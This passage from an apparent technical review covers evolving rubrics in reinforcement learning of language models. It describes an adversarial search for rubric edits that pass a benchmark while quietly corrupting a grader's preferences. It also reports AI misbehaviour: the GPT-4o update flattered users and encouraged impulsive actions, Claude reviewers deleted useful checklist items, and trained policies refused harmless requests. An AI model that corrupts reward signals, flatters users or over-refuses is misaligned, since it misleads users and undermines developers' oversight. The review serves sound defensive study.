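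2. Show another model, o3-mini, one response from each set, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Do this for eight pairs.
3. Merge the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Grade the responses on the original and new criteria together, and update the policy.

The new criteria don't accumulate. At the next step, the method starts from the original rubric again.

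To justify adding criteria, Rezaei and colleagues suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum over a full set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The training update then differs from the ideal one by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_i|$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters, and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving the missing weight halves the largest possible error, but only if the grader's verdicts are correct and every added criterion belongs to the true set. If o3-mini adds a criterion unrelated to quality, it introduces an error that the formula doesn't include.

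The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. For evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded responses to held-out prompts using only human-written criteria. The table also shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond results come from separate runs on science and mathematics prompts. All figures are percentages.

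| Training rubric | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Fixed, human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

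Training on the fixed rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for length. This fits the earlier evidence that rubrics reward longer answers. OnlineRubrics added another 8.6 points before the adjustment and 2.4 after it. Some of its new criteria discouraged padding, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". However, a fixed list of general criteria did just as well on the length-adjusted win rate.

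On the held-out rubrics, criteria drawn from single responses did nearly as well as criteria drawn from comparing two responses, although they did worse on the other measures. The method's GPQA gain over the fixed rubric amounts to only about four of the test's 198 questions.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria for each prompt from the results of a web search, and these stay in place throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's responses to the prompt, including what the policy found in its searches. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or new information and negative ones for shared faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get more accurate citations. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses,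 giving no, half or full credit for each criterion.

To keep the rubric short, the method then drops any added criterion on which every response got the same score. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only a fixed number from the top. If a criterion gets only yes-or-no verdicts and a share p of the responses meet it, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

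The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the responses meet the criterion. A trivial criterion that four of eight responses meet therefore ranks above a penalty for dangerous advice that only one of them gives (σ = 0.33). If there is room for only one, the method drops the penalty. It also drops penalties that have succeeded. Once no response copies its sources, for example, the criterion against copying no longer separates the responses and is removed. The policy could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 detected it. The initial criteria avoid this problem because they are permanent.

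Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Without the evolving criteria, scores on three of those benchmarks were up to 2 points lower, though the gap was still widening after 2,500 steps. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on rubrics, whether or not they were revised. The rubric writer's knowledge mattered about as much as the revisions. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics over 500 steps, the average was 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, 55.6 with criteria written without one, and 54.8 with one general rubric for every prompt.

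Shao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, to write the rubrics and grade responses. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with GPT models in both roles. The benchmarks used rubrics that people had written or checked, so the improvement wasn't limited to Qwen3-8B's grades on its own rubrics.

### Training the rubric writer or the grader

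In both of those methods, the model that writes the criteria stays the same during the run. Other methods train the writer, the grader or both, as ARGO did when it fitted rubrics to an existing reward model.

Rubric-ARM uses reinforcement learning to train a rubric writer and a grader in turns. One stays fixed while the other trains, so each has a stable target during its turn, although both can change a lot over a full run.

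EvoLM trains the rubric writer but keeps its grader frozen. As Shan and Shao describe it, the method builds pairs of preferred and rejected responses from the policy's outputs. The signal for a rubric R is then the margin by which the grader, using that rubric, scores the preferred response y<sup>+</sup> above the rejected one y<sup>−</sup>:

$$\text{margin}(R) = s_R(y^+) - s_R(y^-)$$

If the grader gives the two responses 8 and 5 with one rubric and 7 and 6 with another, the margins are 3 and 1. Training makes rubrics with larger margins more likely. During training, specific criteria such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48" replaced vague ones such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy". A weak grader can easily check for the number 144. But if 144 were wrong and the preferred response contained it, the margin would still be large, and the rubric writer would learn to put wrong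 answers in its rubrics.

Shan and Shao don't rank such methods by their results, because the methods use different models, benchmarks and training procedures. Fan and Yoon do compare their own method, MetaRubric, with training on a fixed rubric. MetaRubric divides training into stages and holds the rubric fixed within each one. At the end of a stage, it first adjusts the weights. It groups similar criteria together and finds the share of criteria that the policy fails in each group, L<sub>g</sub>. The weight of a criterion in group g is its starting weight ω multiplied by e<sup>τ<sub>g</sub></sup>, and the update is

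$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

where L̄ is the average failure rate across groups and η sets the size of the step. Suppose η is 0.5 and the average failure rate is 40%. A group that fails 70% of the time gains 0.15 in τ, which raises its weights by 16%. A group that fails 10% of the time loses 0.15, which lowers its weights by 14%. Limits on τ prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same kind.

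A language model then rewrites an ambiguous criterion, using one of the policy's responses. MetaRubric accepts the new text only if it brings the grader's verdicts on held-out responses closer to a reference panel's by more than a set margin, and if a separate review confirms that the requirement itself hasn't changed. By the end of the HealthBench run, the method had revised 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46.

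MetaRubric also changes how the policy earns its reward, for example by giving no credit for a criterion unless the response contains the required content and supports it. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. PubMedQA consists of medical research questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 judged the HealthBench-Hard responses for accuracy.

| Training method | PubMedQA | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
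| None | 52.6 | 8.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 72.4 | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed rubric | 76.6 | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.0 |

MetaRubric clearly beats ordinary GRPO. But with a fixed rubric, Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did about as well as MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard and closed most of the gap on PubMedQA. A developer could try this change first, since it is much simpler. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, which is the best evidence that the revisions themselves help.

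Fan and Yoon also retrained the policy from the start on the final version of the rubric. The retrained policy scored only 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest the order of revisions matters, because criteria that suit the policy late in training may not suit it at the beginning. They ran each configuration only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. If the result holds, the final rubric was fitted to one policy's remaining mistakes rather than being a better general description of a good answer, and developers couldn't count on it working as well for the next model.

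### Splitting a saturated criterion

RuACT leaves the original criteria in place and adds narrower ones beneath any that all eight responses in a group meet. For each such criterion, a language model proposes up to five narrower versions, given only the prompt and the criterion. The grader marks the responses on each version, and RuACT keeps up to three that some responses meet and others fail. If too few qualify, it asks for more proposals once.

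The original criterion, called the parent, then shares its weight w with its m narrower versions, called children. A response receives

$$w\left[(1-\lambda)\,e + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_k\right]$$

points, where e is the verdict on the parent and e<sub>k</sub> the verdict on child k. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so the parent keeps half the weight and the children share the other half. However many children there are, the family never counts for more than the parent did. When a later group contains a response that fails the parent, the parent counts in full again.

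In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks which muscles are involved in breathing out. All eight responses met a criterion about the abdominal muscles raising pressure in the abdomen. The three children asked what the external oblique, the internal oblique and the transversus abdominis each do. If the parent is worth 4 points, the rewards change as follows:

| Responses | Children met | Points before | Points after | Difference from the new average |
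|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 4.00 | +1.17 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 of 3 | 4 | 3.33 | +0.50 |
| 2, 5, 7 and 8 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 2.00 | −0.83 |

Some of the new contrast in this example seems to be grading error. The third child concerns raising abdominal pressure, which Responses 4 and 5 both mention. Response 4 states that the transversus abdominis "contracts to increase abdominal pressure, helping push the diaphragm up", and Response 5 states that the same muscle "contracts to increase abdominal pressure, assisting in expelling air". The grader gave credit to Response 4 but not to Response 5. Keeping only the children that divide the responses will tend to select for such errors.

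To check whether the contrast reflected quality, the researchers compared the rewards with an independent judge's opinions on 300 new groups of responses. The judge agreed with the rewards' ordering of two responses 57.7% of the time with the parents alone and 60.8% with the children added. Shuffling the children so that they no longer matched their parents let the rewards separate slightly more pairs but lowered agreement to 53.6%, which shows that criteria can separate responses for reasons other than quality.

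RuACT has a second component for criteria that every response fails. It shows the failed criteria to a copy of the policy, which helps teach the policy to meet those criteria without seeing them. With Qwen3-4B, the average score on four benchmarks was 56.5 for ordinary GRPO, 57.3 for splitting alone, and 59.1 for the full method. Giving more weight to the criteria that already separated the responses also reached 57.3. Splitting made a larger difference with Qwen3-1.7B, raising the average from 45.0 to 47.0, while reweighting reached only 45.3. The full method produced longer responses than GRPO, so a judge that favours length could account for some of the gain.

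### Fixed or changing rubrics

When the rubric and grader are both fixed, scores are comparable over time, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 means that later responses earned more credit by the same standard. When the rubric changes, the average reward can fall because the policy got worse or because the new criteria are harder. Changing the rubric doesn't disrupt the training update, because all the responses in a group are still graded against the same rubric. A developer can therefore let the training rubric change and measure progress with a second, fixed rubric, as Rezaei and colleagues did.

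With a fixed rubric, the policy has the whole training run to learn to exploit the gaps. New criteria can close a gap soon after the policy finds it, but only if the rubric writer recognises the behaviour as a fault. If the writer sees it as a strength, revision makes the problem worse, even though each change looks reasonable. Suppose some responses about chest pain end with a warm closing, and the writer adds a criterion for a supportive tone. Training spreads the closing to every response. A pruning rule like DR Tulu's then drops the criterion because it no longer distinguishes between responses, but the policy keeps the habit, and a new criterion may reward even more warmth.

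Shan and Shao warn of such feedback loops in systems where the rubric and the policy change together. Keeping part of the standard fixed should limit them. OnlineRubrics keeps all the human-written criteria, DR Tulu keeps its initial ones, RuACT limits the weight of its additions, and MetaRubric checks each rewrite against the original requirement. Rubric-ARM is more vulnerable to feedback loops because both its rubric writer and its grader change. Researchers could test for a loop directly by planting a known bias in the rubric writer, as Wang and colleagues did with a grader.

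Without such a test, the best protection is a judge that takes no part in the revisions. The four studies that report comparisons with a fixed rubric all had some check of this kind:

| Study | Check outside the training loop | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Answer key (GPQA-Diamond) | 36.2 | 38.1 |
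| Shao and colleagues | Benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics | up to 2 points lower | – |
| Fan and Yoon | Answer key (PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B) | 72.4 | 78.4 |
| *RuACT* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Qwen3-4B, splitting only) | 56.5 | 57.3 |

RuACT also reports grades for the same responses from a second outside judge, Qwen3.7-Max. Splitting raised that judge's average score from 56.0 to 57.1, so the gain doesn't depend on one judge. MetaRubric has the largest gain in the table, but that gain includes the effects of both the stricter reward and the revisions.

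The answer keys are the most independent of these checks, but they only show whether the policy's answers are correct, so they can't detect a habit such as the warm closing. The other checks rely on language models, which may favor the same habits as the model that wrote the criteria.

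## How a revision can shift the grader's preferences unnoticed

A revised rubric can do well on the benchmark a developer uses to check it and still change how the grader scores responses to other prompts. The effect on training depends on whether the revision changes the grader's strictness or its ranking of the responses.

### Strictness and ranking

Suppose a developer adds a 2-point criterion to the chest-pain rubric for giving the nearest hospital's telephone number. The rubric now has 16 points available instead of 14, and none of the four responses gives the number, so the average reward falls from 0.71 to 0.63. The advantages don't change, so the stricter grading has no effect on the training update.

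Now suppose the developer instead raises "explains possible causes" from 2 points to 6, because users have asked for better explanations.

| Response | Points before | Advantage before | Points after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (meets everything) | 14 | 1.18 | 18 | 1.63 |
| B (omits the causes) | 12 | 0.59 | 12 | 0.00 |
| C (only the emergency advice) | 9 | −0.29 | 9 | −0.82 |
| D (information and false reassurance) | 5 | −1.47 | 9 | −0.82 |

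Response D, which tells the user the pain is surely harmless, now ties with C, which gives correct but brief emergency advice. If the causes were worth 7 points, D would rank above C. The average reward falls only to 0.67, a smaller drop than the harmless edit produced, so a developer who judged the edits by the average would worry about the wrong one.

Strictness matters in some set-ups. If a developer uses a pass mark to select training examples, a stricter rubric changes which responses qualify. If the reward is 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, one demanding criterion can give every response in a group a reward of 0, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt.

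### Rubric-induced preference drift

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that editing a rubric can make a grader worse elsewhere while keeping its accuracy on a benchmark. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. Unlike in criteria drift, where people's standards change, the trusted labels stay fixed and the grader's judgments move away from them.

The definition uses two datasets. The developer tests the rubric on the benchmark, then applies it to the target, a different set of prompts where the developer can't check the grader directly. If R is the old rubric and R′ the new one, drift has occurred when both of these conditions hold:

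$$\text{Agr}(R';\ \text{benchmark}) \ge \text{Agr}(R;\ \text{benchmark}) - \epsilon$$

$$\text{Agr}(R';\ \text{target}) < \text{Agr}(R;\ \text{target}) - \tau$$

Agr is the share of response pairs on which the grader's choice matches the trusted label. The tolerance ε is the small loss the developer accepts on the benchmark, and τ is the smallest loss on the target that counts as drift.

These conditions measure only accuracy, so a grader that became more erratic on the target would also meet them. The researchers describe the drift as directional, meaning the new errors favour a particular kind of response. The evidence for this comes from the wording of the edited rubrics and from the policies trained on the labels those rubrics produced.

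The researchers searched automatically for harmful edits. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubric many times, and the search kept versions with which the grader, Qwen3-14B, maintained its accuracy on the benchmark but agreed least with the labels on the target. The researchers then tested the chosen rubrics on 1,000 new pairs from each dataset. The two pairings with UltraFeedback concern helpfulness, and the other two concern harmlessness.

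| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 → 52.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 54.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 → 54.7 |
| Anthropic hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 → 62.7 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the edited rubric made a fairly good grader nearly useless on RMB, while its benchmark score rose. That 27.9-point loss is unusually large. On three other pairings in the paper's appendix, the search caused losses of 1.6 to 3.9 points, and the median loss over all seven pairings is 4.6 points.

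The edited rubrics also made graders that weren't used to choose them less accurate. Accuracy on the four targets fell by 2.1 to 21.7 points with Gemma-3-27B and by 3.9 to 18.8 points with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the grader and tested the resulting rubrics on three models. They call the harmlessness results from this repeated search mixed because they measured the gap between benchmark and target accuracy, but target accuracy itself fell in all twelve comparisons.

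### What the edits said

The original helpfulness rubric included "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among its criteria. The edited versions replace these with conciseness and make it the tiebreaker when two responses are nearly equal. One prompt asked what a startup founder might say at a party to describe a marketing business. The grader chose the response with several phrasings under the original rubric, which matched the label, but chose the response with a single phrasing under the edited one.

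The edits made the harmlessness rubrics favour refusal more. When a user intends harm, the rubric that did so badly on RMB treats any elaboration as less safe than a simple refusal, even an explanation of why the request is wrong. Each of these instructions sounds reasonable. In blind comparisons, two language models and human readers mostly judged the edited rubrics better than the originals.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the edited rubrics aren't poorly written, and the comparisons support that. But the researchers asked which rubric was better designed, not what had changed. A reviewer who compared the old and new texts would see that the edit removed "level of detail" and added a preference for brevity. The reviewer might still approve the edit, since the text doesn't show how many verdicts it will reverse.

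### From the labels to the policy

The researchers had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 response pairs from each dataset in two of the pairings, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They trained a policy on each set of labels by direct preference optimisation and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the policies' responses. On target prompts, the policy trained with the edited rubric won only 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons.

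A policy trained and tested entirely on benchmark prompts also did worse with the edited rubric, winning 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons. The grader's accuracy on those prompts had hardly changed, but two rubrics that are each right about 73% of pairs can be wrong about different pairs. Scattered mistakes partly cancel in training, but if the mistakes mostly favour shorter responses, the policy learns to be short. In the paper's examples, the trained policies gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have helped, and refused harmless requests.

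The helpfulness comparison isn't quite neutral, since DeepSeek-V3's instructions were nearly word for word the original rubric and would favour the policy trained with it. Separate reward models, which don't read those instructions, also favoured that policy, with the other policy winning around 40% of comparisons on target prompts.

### Three remedies that only partly worked

Ding and colleagues tested three common precautions: showing the grader a few correctly judged examples, taking a majority vote of three different graders, and requiring the edited rubric to preserve accuracy on a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy the grader still lost with each one.

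| Target | No remedy | Examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting helps when graders make different mistakes, but these three followed the same instructions. The figures may even overstate how much voting helped, because the researchers compared the vote under the edited rubric with Qwen3-14B alone under the original. If voting also improves accuracy under the original rubric, the edit lowered accuracy more than the table shows.

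The second benchmark was the most useful of the three in the other pairings, but it didn't help with RMB. Accuracy on the second benchmark rose from 86.9% to 89.2% with the rubric that lost 27.9 points on the target. This is a worst case, because the researchers were still picking the most harmful rubric that passed both benchmarks. A developer who isn't trying to do harm would pick that rubric only by bad luck.

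### How much drift happens by accident

The paper also includes more ordinary ways of refining a rubric, and these give some idea of the risk to an honest developer. The most useful is one the researchers call Overfit. It runs the same search but tries only to raise accuracy on the benchmark. These are the changes in target accuracy, in percentage points:

| Target | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | DeepSeek-V3 |
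|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | −1.5 | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Creative writing | −0.9 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| RMB | +2.4 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | −4.7 | −1.0 | −3.8 |

Accuracy fell in seven cases and rose in four, with an average loss of about half a point. With 1,000 test pairs, changes of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. So ordinary refinement can cause real drift, perhaps 4 or 5 points in a bad case, but it can also improve accuracy, and none of these losses is close to the loss of 27.9 points. It is unclear from the appendix whether target data was also used in the final choice of the Overfit rubric. If it was, these losses overstate accidental drift.

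The other methods aren't evidence of accidental drift. In one of them, Random Search, DeepSeek-V3 wrote rubrics from general guidelines without any feedback. With Qwen3-14B, these rubrics caused drops of 2.1 to 4.7 points, and the researchers cite one of them as evidence that drift can appear without anyone optimising for it. But they had chosen each rubric from up to 30 candidates because it agreed poorly with the target labels. The result shows how large a drop the worst of many undirected rewrites can cause, and a typical rewrite would probably cause a smaller one.

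In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied drift that nobody was looking for. The main task was to grade security reports on 12 made-up cloud computing systems. The researchers had planted the security flaws themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist. They asked Claude models to review the checklist for ambiguities and gaps four times in a row, without showing the models any labelled reports.

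A handwritten checklist initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it four times, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had added requirements that weren't part of the task, chiefly that a report recommend how to fix each problem. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, the pass rate fell to 63.9%.

Another checklist had been revised once, based on human-style pass or fail labels, and the revision had added an open question about whether the report missed any other real weakness. With that question, the checklist caught every report that omitted a weakness the checklist's author hadn't anticipated. Opus deleted the question in nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one note, and the catch rate fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Across all the reviews, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that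 no other item caught, and only 2 had helped to fail a correct one.

Much of this is a change in strictness, but the rankings change too. Suppose a developer used the stricter checklist as an all-or-nothing reward, and the policy wrote eight correct reports for a prompt. If each report had an independent 5.6% chance of passing, all eight would fail 63% of the time, and the policy would get no training signal from them. In the remaining cases, the reports that passed would tend to be those with recommendations, so the policy would learn to add recommendations whether or not the developer wanted them.

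Asgari and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, which accepted a revision only if it did little damage to the grading of 36 labelled reports from four of the systems. It rejected both rounds of revision in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed none of the verdicts on those reports. On the other eight systems, the new checklist passed 17 of 24 correct reports, compared with 23 before. Ding and colleagues produced the same pattern on purpose. Tests written by the reviewing model were no better. In another trial, the grader's verdicts matched the ones the model intended on at least 71 of 72 invented reports, but the checklist failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct.

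### Why the wording is a poor guide

An edit's effect on the grader's verdicts can be much smaller or larger than the change in meaning suggests, so a developer can't reliably judge an edit by reading it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Mistral-7B, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The verdicts should have reversed too, but only 16.8% did for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model wrote them, although the researchers checked a selection by hand.

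Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also change verdicts. The benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 graders the same 880 items under two equivalent instructions. On all four tasks, each grader's verdicts agreed less between the two instructions than between repeated runs of the same instruction. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases.

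*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) suggests limiting this by translating the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusting the scores afterwards. In its tests, the scores stayed relatively stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric. A fixed specification can't help when the developer has changed the criteria on purpose and misjudged the effect.

### Choosing the best of several rewrites

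Since the effects of a revision are hard to predict, a sensible developer will write several versions and keep the one that agrees best with trusted labels. That version's score tends to overstate its quality because it was selected partly for luck, an error often called the winner's curse.

Suppose a developer tests ten rubrics on 200 labelled items, and each rubric's true agreement with the labels is 85%. The standard error of one score is

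$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking rubric would therefore score about 3.9 points above its true agreement, although all ten are equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the corresponding factors as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, so trying more versions increases the error, but slowly.

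The calculation assumes that the rubrics' errors are independent, which they usually aren't, because the developer tests all of them on the same items. If the sample happens to contain many easy items, every score rises together and no rubric gains an advantage. Only items on which the rubrics' verdicts differ can separate them. If any two of the rubrics differ on a share q of the n items, the average overstatement for K equally accurate rubrics is about

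$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

where κ<sub>K</sub> is the factor for K candidates. Ten rubrics that differ on 10% of items give an overstatement of 2.4 points. If they differ on only 4%, it is 1.5 points. Shared items therefore make the comparison fairer, but small rewrites of one rubric may also have real differences of only a point or two, which the remaining error can still hide.

The error can lead a developer to accept a harmful edit. If a new rubric is truly 2 points worse than the old one and gives different verdicts on 10% of the 200 items, it still has about a 16% chance of scoring higher. If the developer tries ten such rubrics, the chance that at least one scores higher is more than half.

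Hu and Tang measured the problem in loops where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own task instructions and kept any version that scored better. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. When the loop used the same 16 items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The instructions were for classifying questions and solving mathematics problems, so the figures may not carry over to rubrics. But a developer who revises a rubric many times against one labelled set is running the same kind of loop.

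*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends testing the chosen rubric on labelled items that weren't used to choose it, which avoids reporting the inflated score. But testing on new items from the same benchmark doesn't detect preference drift. The rubric that failed on RMB did well on 1,000 new benchmark pairs, and the failure appeared only on a different kind of data (the next section covers testing each kind separately).

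### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The best-known case of a change that passed its tests and shifted a model's behaviour involved a mix of reward signals. The published accounts do not indicate that anyone had edited a rubric. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

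OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer report describes several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and then combined, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

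Two changes that are each safe alone can be harmful when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering response −1 point, and signals based on user approval give it +2. If a developer moves 20% of the weight to user approval, flattery scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so training still discourages it. A second change that moves another 20% also gives −0.4 when tested alone. With both changes, flattery scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, and calls its account an early assessment.

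The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Unlike a benchmark, this trial covered the target population, but it measured approval through ratings, preferences and usage, and users who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial just as they do in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

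OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

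The new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but a person would first have to notice any other habit. The expert testers in April sensed a change in tone and style, but none explicitly identified it as sycophancy. Sodhi and colleagues cite GPT-4o's sycophancy as the kind of failure that ARGO's extracted rubrics could reveal before training, though they haven't shown that ARGO would have caught it.

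## Testing a revision before training on it

Before training on a revised rubric, a developer can look for unexpected effects by grading existing responses with both the old and new versions. The procedure below starts with the checks that need fewer resources. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, so the table shows what supports each step.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the reason for the change and its predicted effect | Reasoning |
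| 2. Change the rubric or the grader, not both | Reasoning, and one experiment in which wording and grader interacted |
| 3. Regrade an anchor set and stored responses under both versions | Experiments with AI graders |
| 4. Read the verdicts that flipped | Standard statistics and reasoning |
| 5. Compare the results by slice | Experiments with AI graders |
| 6. Test on data not used in editing | Experiments with edited rubrics |
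| 7. Run a short training comparison | Reasoning |
| 8. Set conditions for rollback | Reasoning |
| 9. Record which version graded which data | Reasoning, and one study that lost access to a grader |

### Predict the effect and change one thing

The record can be short. For an edit that changes "names warning signs" in the chest-pain rubric to "names at least two warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm or jaw", the developer might write that graders have been crediting responses that only allude to warning signs, and that the edit should stop this. Responses that name only one sign should also lose their 3 points, and verdicts on the other criteria should stay the same. If the verdicts on emergency help also change, the developer knows the edit had an unintended effect.

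Zhang and Yang (2026) did this more formally in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of what happens when a newer model replaces a grader. They fixed the prompts, settings and analysis code for each stage before seeing any of its grades. They tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter, and found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.

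Changing only the rubric or only the grader lets the developer attribute any difference to that change. Sometimes both have to change, for example because a provider is withdrawing the old grader while the rubric needs repair. The developer can then grade the same stored responses with all four combinations. Suppose these are the average rewards:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 0.60 | 0.61 |
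| New grader | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The new rubric alone adds 0.01 and the new grader alone adds 0.06. If the two effects simply added up, the new rubric and grader together would give 0.67. They give 0.70, so there is an interaction of

$$0.70 - 0.61 - 0.66 + 0.60 = 0.03$$

With the new grader, the edit raises the average reward by 0.04, four times as much as with the old grader. The responses are the same in every cell, so none of the total rise of 0.10 comes from an improvement in the policy. A developer who made both changes in the middle of a run might mistake the rise for progress. A similar table of agreement with trusted verdicts is also worth making, because average rewards don't show whether the rankings got better or worse.

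Zhang and Yang found an interaction of this kind when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but had no effect on the old version. A developer who tested the rewording only on the old version would have missed its effect on the new one.

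### Building an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses with trusted grades. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses one to tell whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the grader changed. The anchors and their human grades stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human grades must come from the grader.

Li tested two changes to a grader on simulated streams of responses drawn from existing datasets. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores on most qualities by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li calls this a silent version change, although it replaces one product with another. Keeping the same model but telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work lowered most scores, by up to 0.23. This second change resembles a rubric edit because it alters only the instructions.

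Li's monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash more reliably with a larger anchor set and more frequent regrading. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five items, it did so in every run on one dataset and 83% of runs on the other.

A developer testing a planned revision can regrade the whole set at once. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of anchors needed is roughly

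$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

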